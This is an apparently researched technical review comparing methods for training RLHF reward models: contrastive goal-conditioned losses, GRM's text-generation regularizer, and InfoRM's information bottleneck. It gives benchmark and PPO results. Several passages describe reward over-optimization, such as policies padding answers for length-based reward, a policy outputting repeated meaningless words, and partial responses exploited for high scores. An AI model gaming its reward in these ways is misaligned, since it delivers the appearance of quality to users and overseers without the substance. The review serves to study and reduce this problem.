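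Eysenbach and colleagues also use separate networks for the source and the goal. Nath and colleagues use one network for both, so the similarity between two states is the same in both directions, although a response can't return from a later state to an earlier one. This symmetry is useful here because the source always comes from a preferred response during training, never from a bad one. A state from a bad response ends up with a low similarity to a good goal only because training has pushed the two apart with the good state as the source and the bad state as the goal.

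The similarity is better described as the output of a classifier that separates states in good responses from states in bad ones. When the training data contains equal numbers of each, this output tracks the chance of success from a given state, which is what a user of the method would want. But it tracks the chance of success for the language model that wrote the training responses, and the policy may fail in different places.

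### Effects on the reward model

For their main experiments, Nath and colleagues used the language model Mixtral-8x7B's solutions to the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that didn't, producing 257,584 preference pairs over 12,518 problems. They trained the reward models for one pass over these pairs, starting from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model that could already solve mathematics problems by writing Python code. The table gives the AUROC of the reward models' scores on the base model's most likely solution to each test problem.

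| Test set | Ranking loss only | Contrastive loss added | Contrastive loss, negatives from any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

Adding the contrastive loss raised AUROC on every test set, by about 0.05 on GSM8K, 0.09 on MATH and an average of 0.04 across the other five. Nath and colleagues count those five as out-of-distribution because no training problems came from them, but they are all mathematics benchmarks too, so the distribution shift is fairly small.

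The last column tests the Q-function explanation. Negatives from arbitrary prompts are closer to what Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem requires, but the reward model trained with them did worse on five of the seven test sets than the one trained with the ranking loss alone. A likely reason is that a network can distinguish states from two different problems by their subject, without learning anything about correctness.

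Shah, Wang and Yan describe a similar shortcut in *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, an undated student report from Princeton University. They trained a small network on countdown, a game in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target. The network saw the four starting numbers, an intermediate set and a later set from the same game, with negatives from other games. It largely ignored the intermediate numbers and learned which results the starting numbers could produce. Its goal representations distinguished even numbers from odd ones but captured little else.

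Nath and colleagues also varied where in the response they sampled tokens. When they took both source and goal tokens from the last tenth of each response, average AUROC on the five out-of-distribution sets was 0.828, almost as high as with tokens from anywhere in the response (0.835), though AUROC on MATH fell from 0.708 to 0.643. This suggests that most of the improvement on unfamiliar problems doesn't depend on training the intermediate hidden states. When they took only the goal tokens from the last tenth, AUROC on MATH fell only to 0.696, but the out-of-distribution average dropped to 0.789, slightly below the ranking loss alone (0.797). This pattern is hard to explain. They list only one random seed for training these reward models, so chance could account for some of the variation and some of the headline gains.

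AUROC on single solutions could improve merely because the scores became more comparable across problems. The contrastive loss might well have that effect, since the simplest way to satisfy it for every prompt at once is to use one shared direction to separate good from bad. Nath and colleagues' rankings of 50 solutions to the same problem are therefore more useful evidence. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly with different ways of using the 50 solutions.

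| Method of choosing the answer | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One solution at random | 74.9 | 40.2 |
| Highest score, ranking loss only | 80.8 | 43.8 |
| Highest score, contrastive loss added | 84.6 | 51.7 |
| Majority vote of all 50 | 84.8 | 55.6 |
| Majority vote of the top five, ranking loss only | 84.3 | 54.0 |
| Majority vote of the top five, contrastive loss added | 86.2 | 59.7 |

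On MATH, picking the solution that the ordinary reward model scored highest was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than picking one at random, and the contrastive model increased that gain to 11.5 points. The contrastive loss clearly helped the reward model compare solutions to the same problem, but majority voting, which needs no reward model, was more accurate than picking either model's top-scored solution.

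Nath and colleagues also scored solutions cut off at various points. The contrastive model's AUROC was higher at most lengths and rose more steadily with the length of the partial solution, while the ordinary model's fluctuated. The hidden states at intermediate tokens therefore seem to have gained usable information about whether a solution will succeed. Nath and colleagues also use the similarities directly to filter solutions and steer a language model's output.

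Within the reward model, however, the score was almost perfectly correlated with the similarity to an average good solution, at 0.98 to 0.99 on partial GSM8K solutions. This is expected, because the linear head computes the score from the same vector that the contrastive loss has organized around one direction. An unfinished response can therefore score highly if it looks promising, and Nath and colleagues recognize that a policy could exploit this. Replacing the linear head with a small multi-layer network reduced the correlation to between 0.87 and 0.92, with a slightly lower AUROC on most test sets.

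The evidence outside mathematics is more limited. Nath and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the 169,352 pairs of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which people compared an assistant's replies. Reward accuracy on the test set rose from 68.2 to 70.5 percent. The test set has about 8,550 pairs, so a difference of this size is unlikely to come from the choice of test pairs, but a different training seed could still change it.

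### Effects on the policy

Nath and colleagues then trained the CodeLlama base model with PPO against each of the two mathematics reward models, using the same settings and the same 49,815 problems. They normalized the rewards, so a difference in the scale of the scores should not have affected the comparison. They also trained a policy with DPO, which needs no reward model. The table shows the average percentage of problems each policy solved over four runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The base model's figures come from earlier work and have no interval.

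| Test set | Base model | DPO | PPO, ranking loss only | PPO, contrastive loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 ± 0.1 | 79.3 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 0.3 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 ± 0.2 | 43.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 0.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 ± 0.8 | 65.8 ± 1.6 | 70.9 ± 1.7 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 62.7 ± 0.5 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 76.9 ± 0.0 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 79.5 ± 0.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 90.3 ± 0.2 | 91.6 ± 0.3 | 93.6 ± 0.3 |
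| SVAMP | 79.6 | 76.6 ± 0.1 | 78.5 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 0.4 |

The policy trained with the contrastive reward model outperformed ordinary PPO on all seven test sets, and their intervals did not overlap on any of them. The average gain, weighted by test-set size, was 1.7 percentage points. The largest gain was 5.1 points on algebra222, or about 11 of its 222 problems.

Ordinary PPO is a weak baseline here because it left the policy less accurate than the base model on four of the seven test sets (MATH, ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP). Part of the contrastive loss's advantage over ordinary PPO came from avoiding this drop in accuracy. On MAWPS, for instance, it gained two points over ordinary PPO but only 0.1 over the base model. On GSM8K, where PPO worked well with both reward models, the contrastive loss accounted for 1.2 points of a total improvement of 4.6.

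The confidence intervals also appear to leave out the variation that comes from training the reward models, which is important. According to Nath and colleagues, the four runs differed in the order of the data and in the starting parameters of the value model, a network that PPO uses to predict rewards. Only one seed is listed for reward-model training, so the four runs in each column appear to share one reward model. If so, the intervals show that these two particular reward models lead to different policies, but not how much retraining both would change the result. Measuring that would require repeating the whole procedure with several reward models for each objective.

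Another experiment extended PPO from one pass through the problems to five, with one run for each reward model. After five passes, the contrastive model's policy was still ahead on every test set, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model had also improved, reaching 80.5 percent on GSM8K, 45.2 percent on MATH and 70.7 percent on algebra222. Those figures are almost identical to the contrastive model's four-run averages after a single pass. On these benchmarks the better reward model may mainly have let the policy learn faster, but on MAWPS the ordinary model's policy never caught up. Accuracy did not collapse with either reward model, so five passes did not cause visible over-optimization. Nath and colleagues suggest that the low learning rate prevented this by keeping the policy from changing much.

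Overall, the better of the two reward models produced the better policy, but the sizes of their gains did not match across individual test sets. MATH had the largest gain in AUROC and one of the smaller gains in policy accuracy, while algebra222 had a below-average gain in AUROC and by far the largest gain in policy accuracy. Nath and colleagues suggest that the policy improved less than the reward model's results might lead one to expect because the preference pairs came from Mixtral and not from the policy. They trained several other reward models, with a wide range of AUROCs, to compare negatives, sampling positions and heads, but ran PPO against only those two. Running it against the rest would have been a much better test of whether AUROC predicts the quality of the policy.

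They also didn't run PPO with the Helpful-Harmless reward model, so all the evidence that this loss improves reinforcement learning comes from mathematics, where developers often don't need a learned reward.

### Contrastive losses that ignore the preference label

Researchers trained reward models contrastively before Nath and colleagues did, using losses that did not involve a goal. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) plotted the hidden states of an ordinary reward model in two dimensions and found that preferred and dispreferred responses overlapped heavily. They tried to separate the two groups by adding one of two existing contrastive losses to the ranking loss.

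SimCSE, a method for learning sentence representations, passes each response through the network twice with different dropout masks. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's activations, 5 percent of them in this case, so the two passes give slightly different hidden states, h and h′. For response i the loss is

−log [exp(cos(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)/τ)]

where the sum covers all the responses in the batch and τ is the temperature. The loss is low when the two versions of a response resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. SwAV, a method from computer vision, avoids comparing responses with one another. It learns a set of reference vectors (50 in the main version), assigns each hidden state to the reference vectors it resembles, and trains the network so that one version of a response predicts the assignment of the other.

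Neither loss uses the preference label, so only the ranking loss supplies information about quality. SimCSE pushes a good response away from other good responses as strongly as from bad ones, so it can make the hidden states more distinct without making quality easier to read from them. In Nath and colleagues' method, by contrast, every negative pair consists of a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

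Wang and colleagues also applied both losses to h₊ − h₋, the difference between the two hidden states in a preference pair, hoping to capture the preference itself. With SimCSE, this partly conflicts with the ranking loss. A linear head ranks every pair correctly when all the differences have a positive component along its weight vector, but SimCSE pushes the differences for different pairs to point in different directions. Both conditions can still hold in a space with thousands of dimensions.

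The experiments used Llama 2 7B and about 170,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wang and colleagues trained policies against the reward models using PPO without a KL penalty, which makes instability easier to see. Rewards were steadier during training with the contrastive reward models than with the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers. They describe the policies trained with contrastive reward models as slightly better, and SimCSE applied directly to the responses as the best overall. The version using differences did less well, which is consistent with the tension described above.

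This is weaker evidence than Nath and colleagues' PPO results. A language model judged the answers, the helpfulness test used only 100 prompts, and Wang and colleagues call their evaluation incomplete and not fully rigorous. They also trained the contrastive reward models with a batch size of 16 and the others with 32, so the contrastive models got twice as many parameter updates in one pass through the same data. That difference alone could have affected the result.

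### Follow-up work

Nath and colleagues presented their method at NeurIPS 2024. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication, and no later work that trains a reward model with the same combination of losses and then tests the resulting policy. The nearest thing to a successor is the report by Shah and colleagues, which cites the method as its inspiration but changes almost every part of it.

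Shah and colleagues wanted feedback on intermediate steps to supplement a program that checks the final answer. They first fine-tuned small language models as contrastive critics, but these were either too slow or failed to learn a useful signal. They then used a small network that read only numbers and judged whether the numbers remaining in a game of Countdown could still produce the target. Its output served as an additional reward in GRPO training. After 1,500 steps, success rates were lower with the critic than with the answer checker alone, at about 70 versus 80 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 63 versus 75 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model had done slightly better with the critic during the first half of training.

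These results are weak evidence about Nath and colleagues' reward model, which is a full language model trained with the ranking loss as well. But they indicate that feedback on partial solutions has to be accurate. When Shah and colleagues replaced the learned critic with an exact search for whether the target was still reachable, Qwen's success rate rose to about 90 percent, so feedback on intermediate steps could help. Shah and colleagues attribute the decline with the learned critic to its errors, which may do more harm once the policy is good at the task.

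## Keeping the language model's features with text-generation losses

Nath and colleagues aimed to change a reward model's hidden states, but other researchers worry that ordinary training already changes them too much. The new reward head starts with random weights, so early training can distort the base model's features to fit those weights.

### How a random head can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Fine-tuning updates every parameter, while linear probing trains only a new final layer. Fine-tuning did better on data like the training set, but could do worse when the test data differed greatly from it. The paper proved that fine-tuning changes the features of the training data more than those of unfamiliar data,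 even with an infinitesimally small learning rate.

For example, suppose the first number in a hidden state already records correctness (1 or 0), the second is always 0, and the new head starts with weights 0.1 and 1. A correct response then outscores an incorrect one by only 0.1. The ranking loss's gradient on each number is proportional to that number's weight in the head, so it is ten times as large for the second number as for the first. Training can reach a gap of 1.2 by making the second number differ by 1.1 between preferred and dispreferred responses. If the network doesn't produce that difference on unfamiliar responses, their gap stays at 0.1. With the features frozen, only the weight on correctness would grow, and the gap of 1.2 would carry over to unfamiliar responses.

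If the base model is frozen, its features may not suit the task. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It trains the whole network on preferences while also training it to keep generating text.

### Two heads on one hidden state

GRM keeps the language-model head, which converts hidden states into next-token probabilities, and places the reward head beside it, so both read the same hidden states. The total loss is

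(1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses. Here y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and dispreferred responses, π is the probability from the language-model head, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β is 0.1:

- SFT (supervised fine-tuning): −log σ(β log π(y₊|x))
- DPO: −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)])
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x)/π(y₋|x)])

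The SFT version trains only on the preferred responses, raising their probability. The DPO versions train the language-model head to rank responses, so the network becomes both an implicit and an explicit reward model. None of the three directly penalizes changes in the hidden states. The score is computed from the last token's hidden state, which isn't used to predict any token of the response, so the text-generation loss can affect that state only through the parameters it shares with earlier tokens.

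The logarithm of σ in the SFT version makes little difference. For a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token, β log π is −10 and the loss is 10.0, almost exactly 0.1 times the ordinary SFT loss. With the default α of 0.01, this loss adds 0.1 to the total, compared with a ranking loss of 0.26 for a score gap of 1.2.

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had already trained scoring models on text in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained models to label mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect, using an equal mix of verification and language data and adding the two losses unweighted. Yang and colleagues added a derivation, a much smaller weight on the language loss, and tests on unfamiliar preference data.

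### Deriving the text loss from an adversary

The derivation begins with a policy that tries to exploit the reward model. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the ranking loss equal to γ times the most that any policy can gain, where the gain is its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from π₀. The policy that gains the most has a known formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

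Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and the policy's gain on a prompt is β log Z(x). Without a further condition, the reward model could reduce this gain simply by lowering every score. Yang and colleagues therefore fix the average reward of a reference set of responses at zero. If that set is the preferred responses, the penalty becomes, apart from a constant,

−γβ × average of log π*(y₊|x)

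This is an SFT loss on the adversarial policy, which is the policy that exploits the reward model most effectively. The loss is small when that policy would still write the preferred responses.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, to which π₀ gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first is preferred and scores 0, the second is dispreferred and scores −1.2, and the third is gibberish that never appears in the training data. If β is 1 and the gibberish scores 3, the adversary writes it 76 percent of the time and the preferred response only 19 percent, so −log π* for the preferred response is 1.66. If the gibberish scores −1, the preferred response has a probability of 76 percent and its −log π* falls to 0.27. The ranking loss is the same in both cases because it uses only the scores of the first two responses.

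Yang and colleagues derive the DPO loss differently, by splitting off part of the ranking loss and rewriting its rewards in terms of π*, which makes Z(x) cancel. The DPO loss therefore adds no protection against the adversary, and they suggest this may be why the SFT version worked better.

Calculating Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, so Yang and colleagues depart from the derivation by replacing π* with the language-model head. The reward determines π* but not the output of a separate head, so a GRM could give gibberish a high reward while its language-model head gives it a low probability. The derivation therefore motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that the loss limits exploitation.

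### Accuracy with plentiful and scarce data

Yang and colleagues trained most of their reward models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives reward accuracy for models built on Gemma 2B and trained on different amounts of Unified-Feedback data. The out-of-distribution tests are HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which consists of human judgements of chatbot answers. The ensemble averages the scores of three ordinary reward models.

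| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen network (%) | Ordinary loss (%) | Ensemble (%) | GRM, SFT loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | – | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | – | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | – | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
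| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

GRM trained on 40,000 pairs was more accurate on both out-of-distribution tests than an ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. On in-distribution data, its advantage over the ordinary model shrank from about three points to one as the training set grew. The out-of-distribution gains were largest at 40,000 pairs but did not shrink steadily with more data.

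In the results for 8,000 pairs, the ordinary model scored 3.7 points lower than the frozen one on HHH-Alignment, which offers some support for the distortion argument. But that test has only 221 comparisons, so the difference amounts to about eight comparisons, and the two models were level on MT-Bench.

The amount of training data mattered more for Mistral 7B. With 400,000 pairs, GRM with a linear head raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 76.3 to 79.5 percent. With 40,000 pairs, average accuracy rose from 68.2 to 78.3 percent, and accuracy on reasoning rose from 57.9 to 82.5 percent. Yang and colleagues also used GRM to train all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one of the largest open preference datasets. The model reached 87.0 percent, while an existing reward model with the same base model and data reached 84.7 percent, so the benefit was not limited to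 LoRA or small datasets.

The choice of text-generation loss made little difference with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000, the SFT version scored 78.7 percent on HHH-Alignment, compared with 76.6 percent for DPO without a reference model and 71.6 percent for ordinary DPO.

### Best-of-n and PPO

To test for over-optimization, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, as the true or "gold" reward. They used it to label 20,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models from Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on those pairs. The policy was always Gemma 2B, and the prompts and PPO settings were the same for every reward model.

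The best-of-n experiments used up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, a KL divergence of about 5. The proxy scores kept rising for every method. The gold scores of some baselines levelled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of 4, while GRM's continued to rise. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM improved the gold score by about 1.5 and the ordinary reward model by about 0.5.

The methods differed more under PPO. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose, but with GRM, both scores rose. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the final policies on 100 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with GRM to the one trained with an ordinary reward model on 68 percent of prompts with the Gemma reward models and 73 percent with the Mistral ones. In one example, a policy trained against the lowest score of an ensemble answered a question about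 flying a kite by repeating the same meaningless words.

Yang and colleagues then flipped a random 25 percent of the training labels and repeated the tests. Most baselines over-optimized more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterwards. This makes sense if the text-generation loss limits how much the network can memorize wrong labels. But random flips are easier to resist than human labellers' systematic mistakes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may not represent real data.

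The PPO runs had no KL penalty, the usual remedy for over-optimization, so they don't show how much GRM would help a developer who already uses a well-chosen penalty.

### Cost and choice of weight

GRM needs no extra data and only one network. The SFT version needs token probabilities for the preferred responses only, while ordinary DPO also needs the original model's probabilities, which usually means keeping a second copy in memory. Even the SFT version needs extra memory for the next-token outputs. With Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, these take up about half a gigabyte for a 1,024-token sequence in 16-bit precision. Training a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 pairs for two epochs took Yang and colleagues about 30 GPU hours, and a 7-billion-parameter one took about 94. The language-model head is unnecessary after training, so scoring takes no more compute than usual.

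The weight α was the most important setting. Yang and colleagues used 0.01 with their default reward head, a small two-layer network, and 0.001 with a linear head. Accuracy on both HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench was lower with a weight of 0 or 0.1 than with values in between.

Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to the right weight. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used the ordinary SFT loss, without σ, on 40,000 pairs. Raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.005 reduced accuracy on the familiar Unified-Feedback data only slightly, from 70.8 to 69.7 percent, which was still better than the ranking loss alone. But accuracy on the unfamiliar HHH-Alignment data fell from 80.7 to 72.4 percent. Tuning the weight therefore requires validation pairs from a different source than the training data. The weight is too high if the ranking loss falls more slowly and accuracy on unfamiliar pairs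 drops. It is probably too low if the results match those of ordinary training and the language-model head gets steadily worse at predicting held-out text.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. An ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.001 should be nearly equivalent to the default version, whose weight of 0.01 is multiplied by a β of 0.1. But their accuracies differed by up to two points in either direction, so small differences between versions of GRM mean little.

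### Later comparisons

Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) added an SFT loss to reward models trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and also tried freezing some of the network's parameters.

| Base model | Test set | Ordinary loss (%) | Some parameters frozen (%) | SFT loss added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unified-Feedback | 69.3 | 66.6 | 72.7 |
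| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 68.3 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RewardBench | 72.8 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HHH-Alignment | 76.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |

The SFT loss helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one on all three tests. Freezing parameters had the same effects on the out-of-distribution tests. This pattern would be expected if the SFT loss works by preserving features, since preservation can help only when the base model's features are good enough for the task, but two base models are too few to establish this explanation.

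Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, repeated the over-optimization tests with the same gold model and policy. When the reward model's training data came from the same source as the prompts, GRM's gold score rose quickly during PPO and then declined. They also trained reward models on Skywork data and tested them on Unified-Feedback prompts. With Gemma 2B, the gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as n increased. With Mistral 7B, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear over-optimization on these prompts. GRM therefore seems to resist over-optimization less dependably than the original results suggested.

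Their own method, SMORM, adds a second head that predicts scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. In comparisons on 500 prompts, GPT-4o rated responses from SMORM-trained policies higher than those from GRM-trained policies 66 to 70 percent of the time, and higher than those from policies trained with the ordinary reward model 71 to 76 percent of the time. The smaller margin over GRM suggests that GRM still produced a better policy than ordinary training. SMORM also learned from attribute labels that GRM did not have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

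Zhang and colleagues also call GRM unstable. They tested four values of its weight, from 0.01 to 10, and its accuracy on RewardBench ranged from about 45 to 65 percent, always below that of the ordinary loss. Yang and colleagues had already found 0.1 too high, so only 0.01 was a fair test. The poor result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss. It conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' main RewardBench table, where GRM beats the ordinary loss, but the baseline figures in that table come from Yang and colleagues.

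### Preserved features or ordinary regularization

GRM's better accuracy doesn't by itself show that the language model's features were responsible, because almost any additional loss might reduce overfitting.

In their most useful control, Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in the SFT loss with web pages, scientific papers and books, which contain no information about preferences. With 400,000 pairs, this text worked about as well as the preferred responses. With 40,000, it raised accuracy from 69.1 to 72.9 percent on MT-Bench, almost the same as GRM's 73.0, and from 70.3 to 74.5 percent on HHH-Alignment, half of GRM's gain. Much of the benefit can therefore come from maintaining general language ability. The rest seems to come from adapting to the kind of response the reward model has to score, rather than from preserving that ability.

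In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested whether extra language training was enough on its own. They trained models on a large set of preference pairs before fine-tuning them on smaller sets. Adding a loss that trained the models to imitate the better response in each pair made the later fine-tuning more efficient. Combining the preference and imitation losses clearly outperformed the imitation loss alone, so the gain depended on learning preferences and text together.

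Regularizers that act only on the scores did less well than GRM. One variant, a simplified form of the adversarial penalty, rewarded high scores for preferred responses and brought no consistent improvement with 40,000 pairs. Label smoothing, which discourages excessive confidence in the labels, raised the Mistral model's reasoning accuracy from 57.9 to 79.7 percent. That is most of the way to GRM's 82.5, so preserved features are hardly needed to explain GRM's large gain in reasoning accuracy. But label smoothing reduced accuracy on safety, and the gold score dropped rapidly when a policy trained against the smoothed reward model.

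These controls make it plausible that the text-generation loss works by preserving the language model's features, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the closest alternatives. They could have penalized changes in the hidden states or parameters directly, or trained the randomly initialized reward head alone before updating the rest of the network. They also didn't measure what the hidden states contained. The text-generation loss might work partly by limiting the spread of hidden-state lengths, which Hong and colleagues consider the main source of over-optimization, but nobody appears to have tested this.

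If GRM does preserve features, nothing in the method selects which ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that a text-generation objective may also preserve a base model's value biases. Features that track style are another risk. Each hard pair in RM-Bench has a concise correct response and a more detailed incorrect one. Zhang and colleagues found that a released 3-billion-parameter GRM ranked only 44.0 percent of these pairs correctly, worse than guessing, although it scored 90.9 percent on RewardBench.

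## Removing information that does not bear on preference

GRM preserves a base model's features whether or not they relate to quality. Other researchers have tried to remove the irrelevant features before they reach the reward head. If the head's input vector doesn't encode response length, the head can't reward length, and a policy can't raise its score just by writing more.

### What incidental features offer a policy

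An incidental feature can harm a policy without having a large weight, if the policy can increase that feature more easily than it can improve its answers. The reward model in the earlier example gives a response 0.7 for being correct and 0.5 for every 100 words. A policy trained against it can gain the 0.7 only once, and the right answer may be hard to find, but adding 100 words is easy and gains 0.5 every time. A wrong answer 200 words longer than a correct one outscores it by 0.3.

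Removing such features is delicate. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes detail, which matters to the people judging, from mere length, which doesn't. A method that followed this distinction would have to discard length and keep detail, although the two usually occur together in the data.

### The information bottleneck

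InfoRM applies an older idea from machine learning, the information bottleneck: a network should pass on as little information about its input as it can while still predicting the label. The reward model gets a short, noisy vector between the hidden state and the score, and computes the score in three steps:

1. A linear layer turns the hidden state into K means, μ, and K spreads, σ.
2. The model draws a latent vector s = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution.
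3. A small network converts s into the score.

The noise limits the information because the score can reliably distinguish two responses only if their means are far apart compared with the spreads. Without noise, even one number could carry a great deal of information in its later decimal places.

Let X be the text of the responses, S the latent vector and Y the preference label. The mutual information I(S; Y) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y, and is zero if the two are unrelated. The objective, which training should maximize, is

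I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The second quantity is the information the latent vector contains about the text beyond what the label provides. Computing either quantity exactly would require distributions over all possible texts, so Miao and colleagues instead train a network to optimize bounds on both quantities.

- **Information about the label.** Any model that predicts Y from S gives a lower bound on I(S; Y), namely the average log-probability it assigns to the true label, plus a constant. With the Bradley-Terry model as the predictor, the log-probability is log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ is the sigmoid function. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing the ranking loss.
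- **Information about the text.** Because the model computes S from the text alone, I(X; S | Y) equals I(X; S) − I(S; Y), so it can't exceed I(X; S). That in turn is the average KL divergence between the latent distribution for one response and the distribution over all responses. Nobody knows the overall distribution, but putting any fixed distribution in its place can only make the average larger. InfoRM uses the standard normal.

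The result is a loss that ordinary training can minimize:

loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋) + β (KL₊ + KL₋), where KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

The KL term is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, which makes the latent vector pure noise. Suppose one latent number has a spread of 1 and a mean of +1 for detailed responses and −1 for the rest. It adds 0.5 to the KL term for each response, or 1.0 for each pair. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.1 to the loss, so keeping the number lowers the total loss only if it reduces the average ranking loss by more than 0.1. With β = 0.001, the threshold is 0.001.

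The original objective penalized only information unrelated to the label. Because of the bounds, the trainable version penalizes all information about the text, and only the ranking loss rewards the network for keeping any of it. InfoRM therefore discards features that do little to predict its training labels. If correct responses are always 100 words longer, length predicts the labels as well as correctness does, so the bottleneck does not push the network to drop length.

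A bound on generalization error offers some further support. It limits the expected difference between the training loss and the loss on new data, and it is smaller when the latent vector holds less information about the input. But the bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and a policy's responses move away from that distribution.

The weight β sets how much ranking accuracy the model gives up for compression. If it is too high, every latent vector becomes noise and the scores no longer distinguish good responses from bad. Miao and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and latent vector lengths of 32, 64 and 128. They trained policies against reward models with different settings, then had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the starting policy on prompts from a harmlessness dataset. A β of 0.1 and a length of 128 worked best. Both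 are the largest values they tried, so larger ones may work better.

### InfoRM's effects on rewards and policies

Over-optimization was easiest to see in a simulation where the true reward was known. The simulation followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model providing the true reward and proxy reward models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the 1.4-billion-parameter policy was trained against an ordinary proxy of the same size, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score rose. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels. A KL penalty also helped the ordinary reward model, up to a weight of 0.001, but InfoRM did better than the ordinary model with any penalty weight they tested.

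In experiments with human preference data, the policy was Vicuna 7B, a chatbot built on Llama 2. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The table shows how often the InfoRM policy won and lost against policies trained in other ways. AlpacaFarm is the out-of-distribution test. WARM is a reward model made by averaging the parameters of several others.

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness, win / loss (%) | Harmlessness, win / loss (%) | AlpacaFarm, win / loss (%) | Summaries, win / loss (%) |
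|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

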